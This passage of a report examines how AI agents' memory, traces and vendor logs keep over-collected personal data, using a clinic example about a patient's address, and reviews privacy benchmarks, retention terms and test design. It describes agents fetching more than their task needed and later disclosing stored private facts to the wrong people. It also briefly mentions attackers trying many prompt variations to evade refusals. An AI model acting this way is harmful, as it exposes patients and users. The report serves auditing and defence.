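Suppose the patient is named Maria Keller and her record warns staff not to disclose where she lives. The clinic's memory writer receives tool results, and the store already contains a colleague's note about parking. The text might change as follows.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Tool result in the context window | Maria Keller, patient 20817. Blood pressure 128/82. National ID on file. Address: 14 Alder Lane. Do not disclose address to callers or visitors. |
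| Fact that the memory writer extracts | Maria Keller lives at 14 Alder Lane. |
| Note already in the store | For home visits near Alder Lane, park behind the pharmacy. |
| Note after merging | For home visits near Alder Lane, park behind the pharmacy. M. Keller is at no. 14. |
| Index entry | A list of numbers calculated from the merged note |
| Receptionist's request in spring | Suggest a route for Thursday's home visits around Alder Lane. |
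| Text that the software adds to her request | For home visits near Alder Lane, park behind the pharmacy. M. Keller is at no. 14. |

The memory writer kept the address but discarded the warning and most of the record, including the blood pressure that the nurse had asked about. Nothing in the merged note shows that the information came from a medical record, and a search for "Maria Keller" or "20817" would miss it. If the clinic has two patients called M. Keller, the note doesn't show which one it refers to.

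The search works properly, because the note is relevant to a route around Alder Lane. The model might still leave the house number out of its answer, but it no longer has the sentence instructing it to do so.

Memory writers can remove qualifications in real systems too. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. When the experimenters edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less in later sessions. This shows that small changes in a note's wording can affect what an agent does later. But the experiment was about certainty, not confidentiality, so it doesn't show how often a writer drops a privacy warning.

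### How much memory loses

There is evidence that memory systems lose a good deal of information, which might seem to protect the patient. In *MemAudit*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 users, each with 31 hidden characteristics such as skills, past events and preferences about how an assistant should help. The users got help with ordinary tasks in which they could reveal these characteristics without naming them. A language model then tried to reconstruct each characteristic from the agent's memory, and another scored the attempt from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same benchmark under the name MEMPROBE.

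| System | Stored items per user | Score from the full store | Score from five retrieved items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 109 | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | 204 | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Every turn word for word | 155 | 0.624 | 0.503 |

On average, the researchers could not recover a substantial part of what they were looking for. Past events were the hardest to recover, with full-store scores of 0.42 to 0.45, compared with about 0.76 to 0.77 for preferences about assistance.

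The last row of the table makes these results much less reassuring. The system in that row kept every word and still scored only 0.624, so its missing points reflect characteristics that users never revealed or that the model couldn't work out from the conversation. A-Mem and Mem0 reached about 98% of that score from their full stores, so by this measure they lost very little of what was recoverable.

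A street name is also easier to recover than a personality trait that someone has only hinted at, because a single line can contain the whole name. The literal details in Yang and colleagues' test are closer to a street name, and most of the systems kept nearly all of them. But in both experiments the information came from what users said in conversation. Neither measures how often a memory writer saves surplus data from a database result, which is the figure the clinic most wants.

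Both experiments support inspecting the store directly instead of questioning the assistant. With Mem0, Ma and colleagues recovered 961 of the 1,550 characteristics from the full store but only 628 through its search, about a third fewer. An assistant that can't produce the patient's address may still have it stored, and a differently worded request could retrieve it.

### An inventory for the clinic

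The clinic can start with one session in which it knows the assistant over-collected, then search each store below for the patient's details. Exact-match searches should include the name, patient number and street, but someone also needs to read a sample of the summaries and notes to catch reworded copies. Traces and vendor logs need a separate search because different people usually control access to them.

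How long these copies last depends heavily on settings. Lin and colleagues warn that sensitive material can accumulate indefinitely in a memory system without automatic expiry or a way for users to delete it.

| Store | Contents | Usual lifetime | Who can read it | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Messages, tool results and retrieved memories for the current call | Until the session ends, or until clearing or a summary removes the item | The person using the session, through the model's answers | Capture the full request, and check whether the vendor's server adds earlier context |
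| Conversation history at the clinic | Messages and tool results, including those the server has cleared from the model's view | Until the clinic deletes it | Staff who can reopen the session, and database administrators | Query the session database |
| Conversation history at the vendor | Messages, tool calls and tool outputs | From an hour after last use to no fixed limit, depending on the feature | Clinic software and staff with access to the stored conversation | List the items and request any optional tool outputs |
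| Session summary | Whatever the summarising model kept | As long as the history that contains it | Anyone who can open that history, unless the vendor encrypts the summary | Read the text, or question the model if the summary is encrypted |
| Prompt cache | Numbers calculated from earlier text | Minutes to 24 hours at OpenAI; until the set cache lifetime ends at Anthropic | Nobody at the clinic can read it as text | Check the usage figures, which show how much cached text a request reused |
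| Long-term memory store | Facts, notes, summaries or whole conversations | Until someone deletes the item, unless the clinic sets an expiry date | Anyone whose requests search the store, and its administrators | Export every item instead of relying on the assistant's search |
| Embedding index | Lists of numbers, sometimes with the original text | Usually as long as the memory item, if the software keeps the two in step | Database administrators, and users indirectly through search | Read the database rows and compare them with the exported items |
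| Memory files | Text that the agent chose to save | Set by the clinic | Staff with access to the folder, and users of any session that can open it | Open the files and read them |

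## Finding the copies in traces and vendor logs

An assistant doesn't normally read its own traces or its vendor's logs, so asking it for the patient's address won't show whether those records contain the address. The clinic's developers and the vendor's reviewers can read them, though.

### What a trace of one question contains

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and many tracing tools use it. It represents a run as a trace made up of spans. Each span covers one step and has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields.

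The trace below is invented, but its message fields follow OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*. In it, a nurse has asked for today's blood pressure reading for Maria Keller, patient 20817, and the developer has chosen to record message content.

| Step | Field | Recorded text | Patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model call | Input messages | The nurse's question | Name and patient number |
| First model call | Output messages | A request for the database tool: patient 20817, all fields | Patient number |
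| Database query | Arguments | Patient 20817, all fields | Patient number |
| Database query | Result | Name, blood pressure, national ID, 14 Alder Lane, warning not to disclose the address | **Whole record** |
| Second model call | Input messages | The question, the tool request and the full database result | **Whole record** |
| Second model call | Output messages | 128 over 82 | Blood pressure |

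The whole record appears twice, first as the result of the database step and again in the input to the second model call. The second copy is there because the input field in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* holds the chat history, including tool results. If a trace records the full history each time, every later call adds another copy. If the nurse goes on to request a referral letter and the session grows to five model calls, the trace has five copies, one in the database result and four in model inputs. A developer who masks only the database result leaves the other four unmasked.

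### Whether the trace records content

A trace that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions contains none of this text by default, because a developer has to opt in to recording input and output messages. The conventions do recommend recording token counts, so even a trace without content would show that the second call was much longer than the first, a hint that the database returned too much.

OpenTelemetry marks these conventions as still in development, so a masking rule that looks for a field by name may stop working if a later version renames the field. The capture setting doesn't prove that message content is being recorded, since developers have switched it on and found none in their spans. The clinic should ask the agent about a made-up patient and check what appears in the trace.

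In AI Studio, Google's console for developers, logging is on by default for calls to the Interactions API, according to Google's *Data logging and sharing*. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) For Generate Content, Google's other main interface, logging is on by default in projects created from 26 October 2026. Both defaults apply to projects with billing enabled, and the logs go to the developer's own Google Cloud project. Google's *Logs and datasets* says logs are kept for 55 days by default, which the developer can shorten to 28, 14 or 7. Each entry shows the full prompt, the response and the context from earlier turns.

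Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a similar log for business customers, which was off by default as of 30 October 2026. If a customer turns it on, Google writes requests and responses to a database table the customer chooses. A clinic that moves from one Google service to the other can therefore start or stop recording patient data without anyone deciding to.

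Other tools display whatever they receive. Phoenix, a tracing tool from Arize, shows full messages, tool definitions and retrieved documents from applications that use the OpenTelemetry format, without requiring changes to their code. Anthropic lets customers export OpenTelemetry data to a service they choose. Once the data is delivered, that service's retention period and access rules apply.

Masking protects the patient most if it happens before export. The clinic's software can replace the address with a marker while building the span, so the tracing service never receives the address. If the tracing service does the masking, the address has already left the clinic. A rule that only hides text on the screen leaves the original in the database.

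None of this works for a log that the model's vendor creates from the request. That log records whatever is sent to the model, so the clinic has to keep the address out of the request, switch the log off or accept that the log will contain a copy.

### Error reports, feedback and test sets

Some of the longest-lived copies come from debugging the assistant. Suppose the letter-writing tool rejects a draft because it is too long. Many programs attach the failed input to the error report, so the report may include the national ID the model put in the draft. The report often goes to a separate error-tracking service, so a search of the traces would miss it.

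A feedback button can have the same effect. As of 8 June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a five-year retention period for data associated with a rating or bug report. If the nurse were using Anthropic's own business app and pressed thumbs-down because an answer was slow, Anthropic could keep the conversation nearly five years longer than an ordinary API request.

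Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that when users of the consumer app have turned off activity saving but send feedback on an answer, they also submit up to 24 hours of earlier chats, including data from connected apps. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

Developers also save real runs as test cases, to check whether a new version repeats an old mistake. The run in which the assistant fetched the whole patient record is an obvious candidate. In AI Studio, Google deletes ordinary logs after the set period, but logs saved to a dataset don't expire. As of 6 November 2026, OpenAI likewise keeps data from its evaluation service until the customer deletes it.

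Developers can also share datasets with Google. Google's *Data Logging and Sharing* lets the company train its models on shared datasets and tells developers not to include personal data. The clinic could avoid sharing personal data by rebuilding the failed run around an invented patient, much as Zhang and colleagues did in their tests.

### What the vendors normally keep

A vendor may hold the same conversation for two unrelated reasons. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, to help it detect misuse. Separately, it keeps application state, the data a feature stores to work. As of 6 November 2026, OpenAI keeps the abuse logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or a safety need requires it. It keeps stored responses for at least 30 days, so the clinic can't assume they will be deleted on day 30. Conversations and the application state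 of hosted agents remain until the customer deletes them.

Google also keeps more than one copy. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, updated on 28 April 2026, confirms that the company keeps prompts, added context and outputs for 55 days, as Kochar and colleagues reported. The AI Studio log is separate, and switching it off does not affect the abuse log.

Anthropic's documents are harder to reconcile. In June 2026, Anthropic said it kept ordinary API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. In December, it told developers that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, but in the same document it described 30 days as "standard data retention". The clinic should plan for 30 days unless its contract sets a different period.

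Business apps can keep agent sessions far longer than the API does. Anthropic stores transcripts from Cowork and Claude Code, its agents for office work and programming, for six years by default if the agents run on a user's machine and Anthropic's Compliance API captures the transcripts. Organisations can set a shorter period, and the period is 30 days for those that have enabled Anthropic's arrangement for health data under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A clinic that checked only the terms for the ordinary API would miss these retention periods.

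Consumer terms apply if a nurse pastes a record into her personal account. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same 30-day limit on storing deleted chats that business customers get, but allows storage for up to five years in de-identified form if the user has agreed to training. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but can't remove it from a model already trained on it.

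| Service and date of terms | How long content normally stays | Who or what may review it | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, 6 November 2026 | Abuse logs up to 30 days; stored responses at least 30 days; conversations and hosted agents until deleted | People, for flagged content under its Safety Retention arrangement | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic API, 4 December 2026 | 30 days as standard; hosted agent transcripts until deleted | For its most capable models, a small group of approved reviewers | Only with express permission |
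| Anthropic business apps, 8 June 2026 | Until the customer deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Automated systems, which flag possible violations | Contract may permit anonymised research use |
| Anthropic consumer apps, 10 July 2026 | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Automated systems, which flag possible violations | If the user allows it |
| Google Gemini API, 28 April 2026 | Abuse logs for 55 days | Authorised employees, for flagged content | Abuse logs only for models that enforce its policies |
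| Google Cloud, 23 November 2026 | Flagged prompts up to 90 days; everything up to 30 days for some advanced models | Authorised employees, for flagged prompts | Not for abuse logs |
| Google consumer apps, 26 October 2026 | 18 months by default; 72 hours if activity saving is off | Google's reviewers and outside contractors, for a subset of chats | Yes, while activity saving is on |

ChatGPT and OpenAI's API have separate terms. In 2025, OpenAI trained on consumers' chats unless they opted out, but by default it did not train on business customers' chats.

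A vendor's handling of data can depend as much on whether the customer pays as on which product they use. Under the April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google did not use paid customers' prompts or responses to improve its products. The December 2024 version let human reviewers read and annotate unpaid input, and Google told users not to submit personal data. A developer who tests the clinic's assistant with one real patient record on a free account may give that patient much weaker protection than the finished product would.

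### Flagged and reviewed conversations

Anthropic may keep data beyond the normal periods if its automated systems flag a conversation as a violation of its usage policy. It may then keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A patient record that describes an overdose or an assault could conceivably trigger a flag by mistake.

Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts from customers on its standard online terms and have employees assess them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from that logging by default. For the most advanced models from outside companies, including Anthropic's Claude Fable and several OpenAI models, Google Cloud instead logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

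Reviewers see a subset of chats from Google's consumer app. Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside contractor, then keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Disconnecting the account does little to protect the clinic's patient, because a chat that includes "Maria Keller, 14 Alder Lane" identifies her regardless of who typed it. The nurse can no longer delete the copy Google keeps.

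The 72-hour option is unavailable for much of the work in which an agent could over-collect. Gemini can use a remote browser, a remote computer for longer tasks, and a user's Google Workspace email and files only while activity saving is on. When Gemini operates an Android app, it takes screenshots of whatever is visible, and Google uses trained reviewers to examine screenshots while activity saving is on.

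### What zero-retention agreements leave out

A zero-retention agreement is a vendor's commitment not to store a customer's prompts and responses after returning the answer. Such an agreement doesn't fully solve the clinic's problem, because its exceptions particularly affect agents. An agent has to store some data to resume work the next day.

| Vendor and date | Agent features that still store data | Other data that remains |
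|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 6 November 2026 | Conversations, hosted agents, files, searchable document stores and evaluation sets | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic, 4 December 2026 | Agents that Anthropic hosts, connections to outside tools, files and code execution | Flagged conversations for up to two years |
| Google Cloud, 30 October 2026 | Deep Research agent sessions for seven days; Interactions API data unless the customer turns storage off | Some logs from Google Search and Google Maps |

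The clinic may not notice when it uses a feature that its zero-retention agreement doesn't cover. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block these features. The request succeeds, and the feature's ordinary retention period applies. The API is stricter under Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement and rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature. For a clinic with many developers, those rejections may be more useful than a shorter retention period that developers can accidentally bypass.

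Even eligible features can leave some data behind after a request. As of 2 September 2026, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements. It also caches a tool's input schema for up to 24 hours after its last use. If a developer lists patients' names as permitted values in a schema, the names enter that cache without the protection that Anthropic gives prompts and responses under its HIPAA arrangement.

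In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as an ordinary option for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days. As of 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still had 30 days as the default minimum, with a temporary exception for eligible customers and a new arrangement under which customers can hold the monitoring data themselves. A headline in the trade publication CX Today from around September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change.

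### Copies at tool providers and cloud companies

Companies other than the model's supplier may also receive the patient's data. Suppose the receptionist's assistant uses Google Maps to plan Thursday's home visits. When Google Cloud's models draw on Google Maps, Google Cloud stores the prompt, any added context and the output for 30 days, and customers can't disable this. The patient's address could therefore remain in a mapping log after the clinic has deleted its own trace. When the models draw on Google Search, Google Cloud stores queries derived from the prompt for up to three days, without linking them to the customer.

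Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common format for connecting tools to models. OpenAI treats these tool servers as third parties, so each server's own retention policy applies to whatever the agent sends it. The clinic needs a list of its tools and the data each one receives, because no setting in its OpenAI account can delete those copies.

Sub-processors, the companies a vendor hires to help run its service, belong on the same list. For requests sent to its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare to decrypt the data within the chosen region. Cloudflare therefore handles the request but does not necessarily keep a copy.

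When a clinic buys a model through a cloud company, it can be unclear where the log is kept. In June 2026, AWS required customers of Claude Fable 5 to accept a setting called "provider_data_share", which instructed AWS to retain data and share it with the model's provider. Google Cloud still required sharing with Anthropic for that model in November. Yet Anthropic wrote in October that retained data stays with the cloud company on both platforms. These statements might be compatible if only flagged material is shared, but none of them establishes that. The clinic should get a written list of every company that will hold the log.

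### Stored conversations that outlasted or escaped their limits

A court order can require a vendor to keep data beyond its published retention period. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The order applied to consumer accounts and to API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise.

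OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but the company kept some of the data it had already set aside. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

This case is direct evidence that a court can suspend the deletion date for data from an agent built on the API. It is much weaker evidence about tool results, because the dispute was over what the model had produced, not what an agent had fetched. It is also the best argument for zero retention, since a vendor can't preserve a patient's record it never stored.

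Logs can also be exposed without a court order. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. Wiz did not establish that anyone had stolen the data, and the chats were not records of agents at work. But an agent's logs would have been just as readable there, and their entries would probably have been longer and more personal.

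In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations began to appear in Google search results because users had ticked a box that made the conversations discoverable, mostly without understanding what they were doing. OpenAI removed the option within days of the publicity. Soon afterwards, hundreds of thousands of conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, turned up in search engines. Both cases involved deliberate sharing rather than leaked logs. They matter for agents if a shared page includes tool results, because the person who presses "share" may have read only the answer.

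In early 2026, Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and exchange messages, had left its database open. The exposed data included private messages between agents, about 35,000 email addresses and some 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. Messages between agents can therefore end up in a poorly protected store outside any model vendor's control. But Moltbook was an unusual experiment, so it is not evidence of how often agent logs leak from hospitals or banks.

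### Why operators and vendors keep logs

Without logs, the clinic may be unable to find out how the patient's data leaked. Suppose she reports that her former partner has learned her address. A trace can show that the assistant fetched the address in October, and a later trace can show that it included the address in an answer to the receptionist. If the clinic has deleted both, it may have to warn every patient whose record the assistant could have opened. Developers also often need the content of a failed run, because a wrong answer can depend on a few words in a tool result.

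Anthropic, however, points out that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and any single attempt may look harmless. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many conversations. A system that deletes each request immediately can't link it to the others.

That is a good reason to keep data for some time, but it doesn't settle how long. For the same broad purpose, OpenAI keeps ordinary API content for up to 30 days, Google's Gemini API keeps it for 55, and Google Cloud may keep flagged prompts for 90. The need to compare requests can't by itself explain these differences. It also doesn't require the vendor to hold the data, now that Anthropic is introducing customer-controlled storage and OpenAI offers automated safety monitoring under a zero-retention arrangement.

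The EU AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to record events automatically (Article 12). Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations using these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as emergency triage of patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

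A tool that only looks up blood pressure readings would probably fall outside the high-risk class, but one that helps decide which patient to treat first might fall within it. Even for a high-risk tool, the Act requires a record of events relevant to risks and to how the system operates, not a copy of every field the system has read. Logs kept for six months can therefore be lawful and useful without including home addresses.

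### Keeping evidence without keeping the address

The clinic can separate the record of what the assistant did from the text it handled. An event log for the nurse's question might have these entries:

- **Time and user:** 9.40, nurse's account
- **Patient:** a code that only the records office can match to a name
- **Tool and request:** patient database, all fields
- **Fields returned:** name, blood pressure, national ID, address, disclosure warning
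- **Fields approved for this task:** blood pressure and patient identifier

This is enough to prove that the assistant over-collected, and it contains neither the street nor the national ID. It is still personal data, because the code can be traced to a patient, so it needs its own purpose and expiry date.

A list of field names can't show whether the assistant later copied the address into a free-text note. Most of the leaks in Hu and colleagues' tests occurred this way. Before discarding the values, the clinic's software could compare each outgoing message with the fields the database returned. If the address appeared in a note to the booking system, the software would log only that fact. As with memory notes, someone should still read a small sample of full runs to catch rewordings.

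The clinic can delete full content much sooner than the event log. Keeping it for seven days, the shortest setting in Google's AI Studio, would let a developer investigate most faults that staff report promptly. If someone reports an incident in that time, the clinic can preserve the affected runs and let the rest expire. A fault discovered in the third week may be impossible to reproduce, but the clinic could still use the event log to identify the patients whose addresses the assistant had fetched and warn them first.

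Few people should be able to open full content, and each access should leave a record. Anthropic describes such a system for its Covered Models, in which no employee can read retained conversations by default, a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. This is the company's own account, but the design is sensible and a clinic can copy it on a smaller scale. A developer looking into a slow query would see timings and field names immediately, but would need a colleague's approval to see the patient's record.

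## Why a short sandbox test misses the problem, and how to build a longer one

Suppose the clinic's supplier tests the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system with made-up patients. Each episode starts with the assistant's memory empty. The tester asks one question as a nurse, searches the answer and any outgoing messages for patient data the nurse didn't need, and resets the system. After 100 episodes, the supplier reports no disclosures. That may be accurate, but the clinic still has almost no idea whether the receptionist will learn Maria Keller's address from the assistant in spring.

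### What a later disclosure requires

Over-collected data can resurface only if software saves it to persistent storage, a later request retrieves it, and the result reaches someone the clinic did not collect it for. None of these steps is likely to happen during the supplier's test.

| Feature of the short test | What it prevents | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory starts empty | Retrieval of anything from an earlier session | Carry memory from one session to the next |
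| One user with one purpose | Disclosure to a colleague or another patient | Add users with different jobs |
| Few records | Confusion between similar patients | Add many patients, some with similar names |
| Episode ends with the task | Any later request | Add later tasks on other subjects |

Because of how the test is designed, an assistant that saved every address it fetched would get the same zero for later disclosures as one that saved none.

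Having few records distorts the result but doesn't force it to zero. Maria's note comes up more often than it would in a busy clinic's store, but the assistant can't confuse her with another M. Keller if the store doesn't contain one.

### What a short test can still find

A short test can detect over-collection and disclosures during the same task. It can also show what the software saved, if the tester waits for the memory writer to finish and opens the memory store before resetting it.

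A tester can also preload memory. The clinic could put the note about parking near Alder Lane into an otherwise ordinary memory store, ask for a route while acting as the receptionist, and see in one episode whether the assistant repeats the house number. This test is quick and easy to repeat, so it belongs in any test plan.

The weakness of preloading is that the tester decides what the note says. In the earlier example, the memory writer dropped Maria's first name and the warning not to disclose her address. A tester who types "Maria Keller, 14 Alder Lane, do not disclose" includes both, which makes the assistant's job easier. It is better to preload notes that the clinic's own memory writer produced from real test sessions.

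### A small risk over many tasks

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured them. Suppose there is a probability of 0.2 that a task leaves a surplus item in long-term memory. If the item is there, each later task discloses it to the wrong person with probability 0.02. The probability of at least one disclosure after *n* later tasks is:

P(*n*) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

Each later task has a 0.98 chance of not disclosing a stored item, so the chance that *n* tasks all avoid disclosing it is 0.98ⁿ. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Multiplying this by 0.2, the chance that the item is stored in the first place, gives the overall chance of disclosure.

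| Later tasks | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 12.7% |
| 200 | 19.6% |

The first row represents the supplier's test, and a clinic could reach the fourth row in a day or two of normal use. The chance of disclosure never rises above 20%, because in the other 80% of cases there is nothing to disclose.

The formula assumes that the 0.02 applies equally to every stored item and every later task, and that the outcome of one task doesn't affect the next. Real memory could easily break these assumptions. Suppose an agent discloses 2% of stored notes in every later task and never discloses the rest. The average rate per task is still 0.02, but the chance after 50 tasks stays at 0.4%, because the same few notes account for all the disclosures.

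The risk can also grow faster than the formula predicts. If the assistant mentions the address in a reply and the memory writer saves that reply, the store has two notes that could disclose it. The risk can shrink if the note expires or newer notes push it out of the top five search results. The 12.7% is therefore not a forecast for any real clinic, and only the zero in the first row holds whatever happens in the later tasks.

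### Why 100 clean runs are too few

The supplier might respond by adding one later task to each run. Under the same assumptions, each two-session run has a 0.4% chance of a disclosure, so the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. In that case, the supplier would report a clean result for an assistant that has the same risk as the one in the example.

If 100 independent runs produce no disclosures, the highest disclosure rate still reasonably compatible with that result (the 95% upper limit) is about 3%, more than seven times the rate in the example. For any test with no disclosures, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Dividing three by a disclosure rate gives roughly the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disclosure at that rate.

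| What each run covers | Chance per run in the example | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| Save, then one later task | 0.4% | 748 |
| Save, then 50 later tasks | 12.7% | 23 |
| Save only, checked in the store | 20% | 14 |
| Disclosure only, with the item preloaded | 2% | 149 |

The 23 long runs involve 1,173 tasks, so they save less work than the number of runs suggests. Testing the stages separately takes much less work. The clinic would need 14 runs to catch the memory writer saving an item and 149 to catch the assistant disclosing one, and it would learn which stage is at fault. It would still need some complete runs, because separate tests can miss problems that arise when one stage affects the next.

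### Whether harmless memory raises the risk

In the worked example, the 0.02 stays the same however much the assistant has stored. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent becomes less safe as ordinary memories build up, with no attacker involved.

Counting bad answers over time can't show whether memory causes them. The researchers ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated for the assistant with memory, but also for one without it, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

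Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the test questions fixed to separate the effect of memory from that of the changing emails. They replayed the first part of a stream of interactions, then froze the agent's memory so it couldn't save anything new and asked it 40 questions. For each later checkpoint, they reset the agent, replayed 200 more interactions than before, and asked the same 40 questions. Any rise in the rate of violations therefore couldn't be due to harder questions.

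They also put each question to the same model with no memory, to exclude answers that would have been unsafe anyway. They attributed a violation to memory only if a language model judge rated the answer with memory unsafe and the answer without it safe, and the unsafe content matched something the software had retrieved.

The streams were about 4,000 made-up interactions at a medical practice, about 4,000 at a university registrar's office, and real Enron mailboxes. The researchers compared eight memory designs. In designs that searched widely through old material, the rate rose with the amount stored and reached roughly 30% to 50% of questions on the made-up streams. The rate stayed fairly flat, often between 10% and 20%, in a design that returned only the most recent items. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, at 5% to 15%, but the pattern was similar. Shuffling the interactions mostly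 left the upward trend in place, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

The researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble for at least one design in a pilot run, so these percentages don't estimate how often an assistant misbehaves in normal use. A random set of questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Violations also included unauthorised promises and contradictions. When people checked a sample of answers, only about a third of the violations they confirmed concerned confidentiality.

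The judge was also too strict. People agreed with only 81 of the 161 cases in which it had attributed a violation to memory, and they found none that it had missed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds. They argue that the judge's mistakes inflate every checkpoint equally and so can't create a trend, but their audit casts some doubt on this. The judge wrongly flagged about 17% of safe answers written with memory and about 5% of those written without it. If having a memory makes false alarms more common, a larger memory might make them more common still.

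A second experiment avoided this problem because it needed no judge. The researchers tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, agents that work inside a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. They planted unique passwords and keys in the system's files, then searched for the exact values in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls. As they added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work, exposure rose in all seven combinations of model and platform they tried. The rates are rough because the test had only 20 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw and reached 30% on SecLaw, a difference of about four tasks.

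The two experiments are good evidence that a nearly empty memory makes an agent look safer than it will be after months of work. In both, the stored material is assumed to have come from correspondence or from a note the agent wrote about its own work. Neither tests surplus fields from a database query.

### Adding up disclosures across tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how disclosures add up when an assistant uses the same memories for many purposes. The study used 10 invented people, each with about 147 stored facts about subjects such as health, money and legal trouble. For each person, the assistant had to write about 46 messages, such as to apply for a loan or explain symptoms to emergency room staff.

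In line with contextual integrity, the researchers labelled each fact separately for each message. They had GPT-5 judge every pair of fact and message from three points of view, from someone very protective of their privacy to someone unconcerned about it, and kept only the pairs where all three judgments agreed. A typical message had about 7 facts that the assistant needed to share and 84 that it should leave out. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so the labels may have favoured it.

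The main measure is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a message where they didn't belong. Each fact counts only once, however often the model reveals it, so the measure can't fall as tasks are added, and the interesting result is how fast it rises. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, it reached 25.1%.

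With five runs per task, the eight models ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o also included the smallest share of the information the messages needed, only 44%, so its low rate came partly from writing less. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In one published example, a message to a landlord about a lease included the date the state suspended the tenant's nursing licence.

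The results also test the formula in the worked example. Mireshghallah and colleagues use the same reasoning for repeated runs. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* in one run, the chance that it reveals the fact at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of being revealed in one pass through the 40 tasks, five passes would reveal about 40% of the facts. The measured figure was 25.1%, which suggests that the model reveals some facts easily and others hardly ever.

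Across different tasks, extrapolating from the first gives too low a figure instead. A constant 0.1% per task would produce only about 4% after 40 tasks, less than half the measured 9.6%, so some later tasks must have drawn out more than the first. A clinic that extrapolates from one measured rate could be wrong in either direction, and would do better to measure at several points.

*CIMemories* assumes that the software has already stored every fact and gives the model all of them each time. In the worked example, this would change the 0.2 to 1 and make retrieval certain, so the benchmark tests only the last stage. Its assistant has no tools and writes a single message. The facts are also about the user it is writing for, whereas Maria isn't a user of the clinic's assistant.

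In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah described the result as a rise from no leakage to 20% over 50 queries. The paper's figures are the ones to use because they are more precise and depend heavily on the number of runs.

Training can slow the accumulation of disclosures. *It Takes Two* (2026) repeated the benchmark with a small Qwen model, which had improperly revealed about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks, counting up to five runs of each. A version trained to take the setting into account stayed below 5%.

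### How far any study follows the data

No published study appears to follow over-collected data from the tool call that fetched it, through long-term memory, to a disclosure in a later session. Zhang and colleagues cover the fetch, but they question the agent while the data is still in its context window. Yang and colleagues start from what users say in conversation, and *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audits what commercial agents store, show and delete.

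The closest study, *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), tests agents that use a web browser. The agent reads a private fact on one website and then does an errand on another, and the user has told it not to share personal details with any site. In one case, the agent learns which trade union the user belongs to and then has to register the user for a community event. It can register through the union or choose "Continue without an organization", and both work. If it picks the union, the event site's log records the user's membership, even though the agent never typed it.

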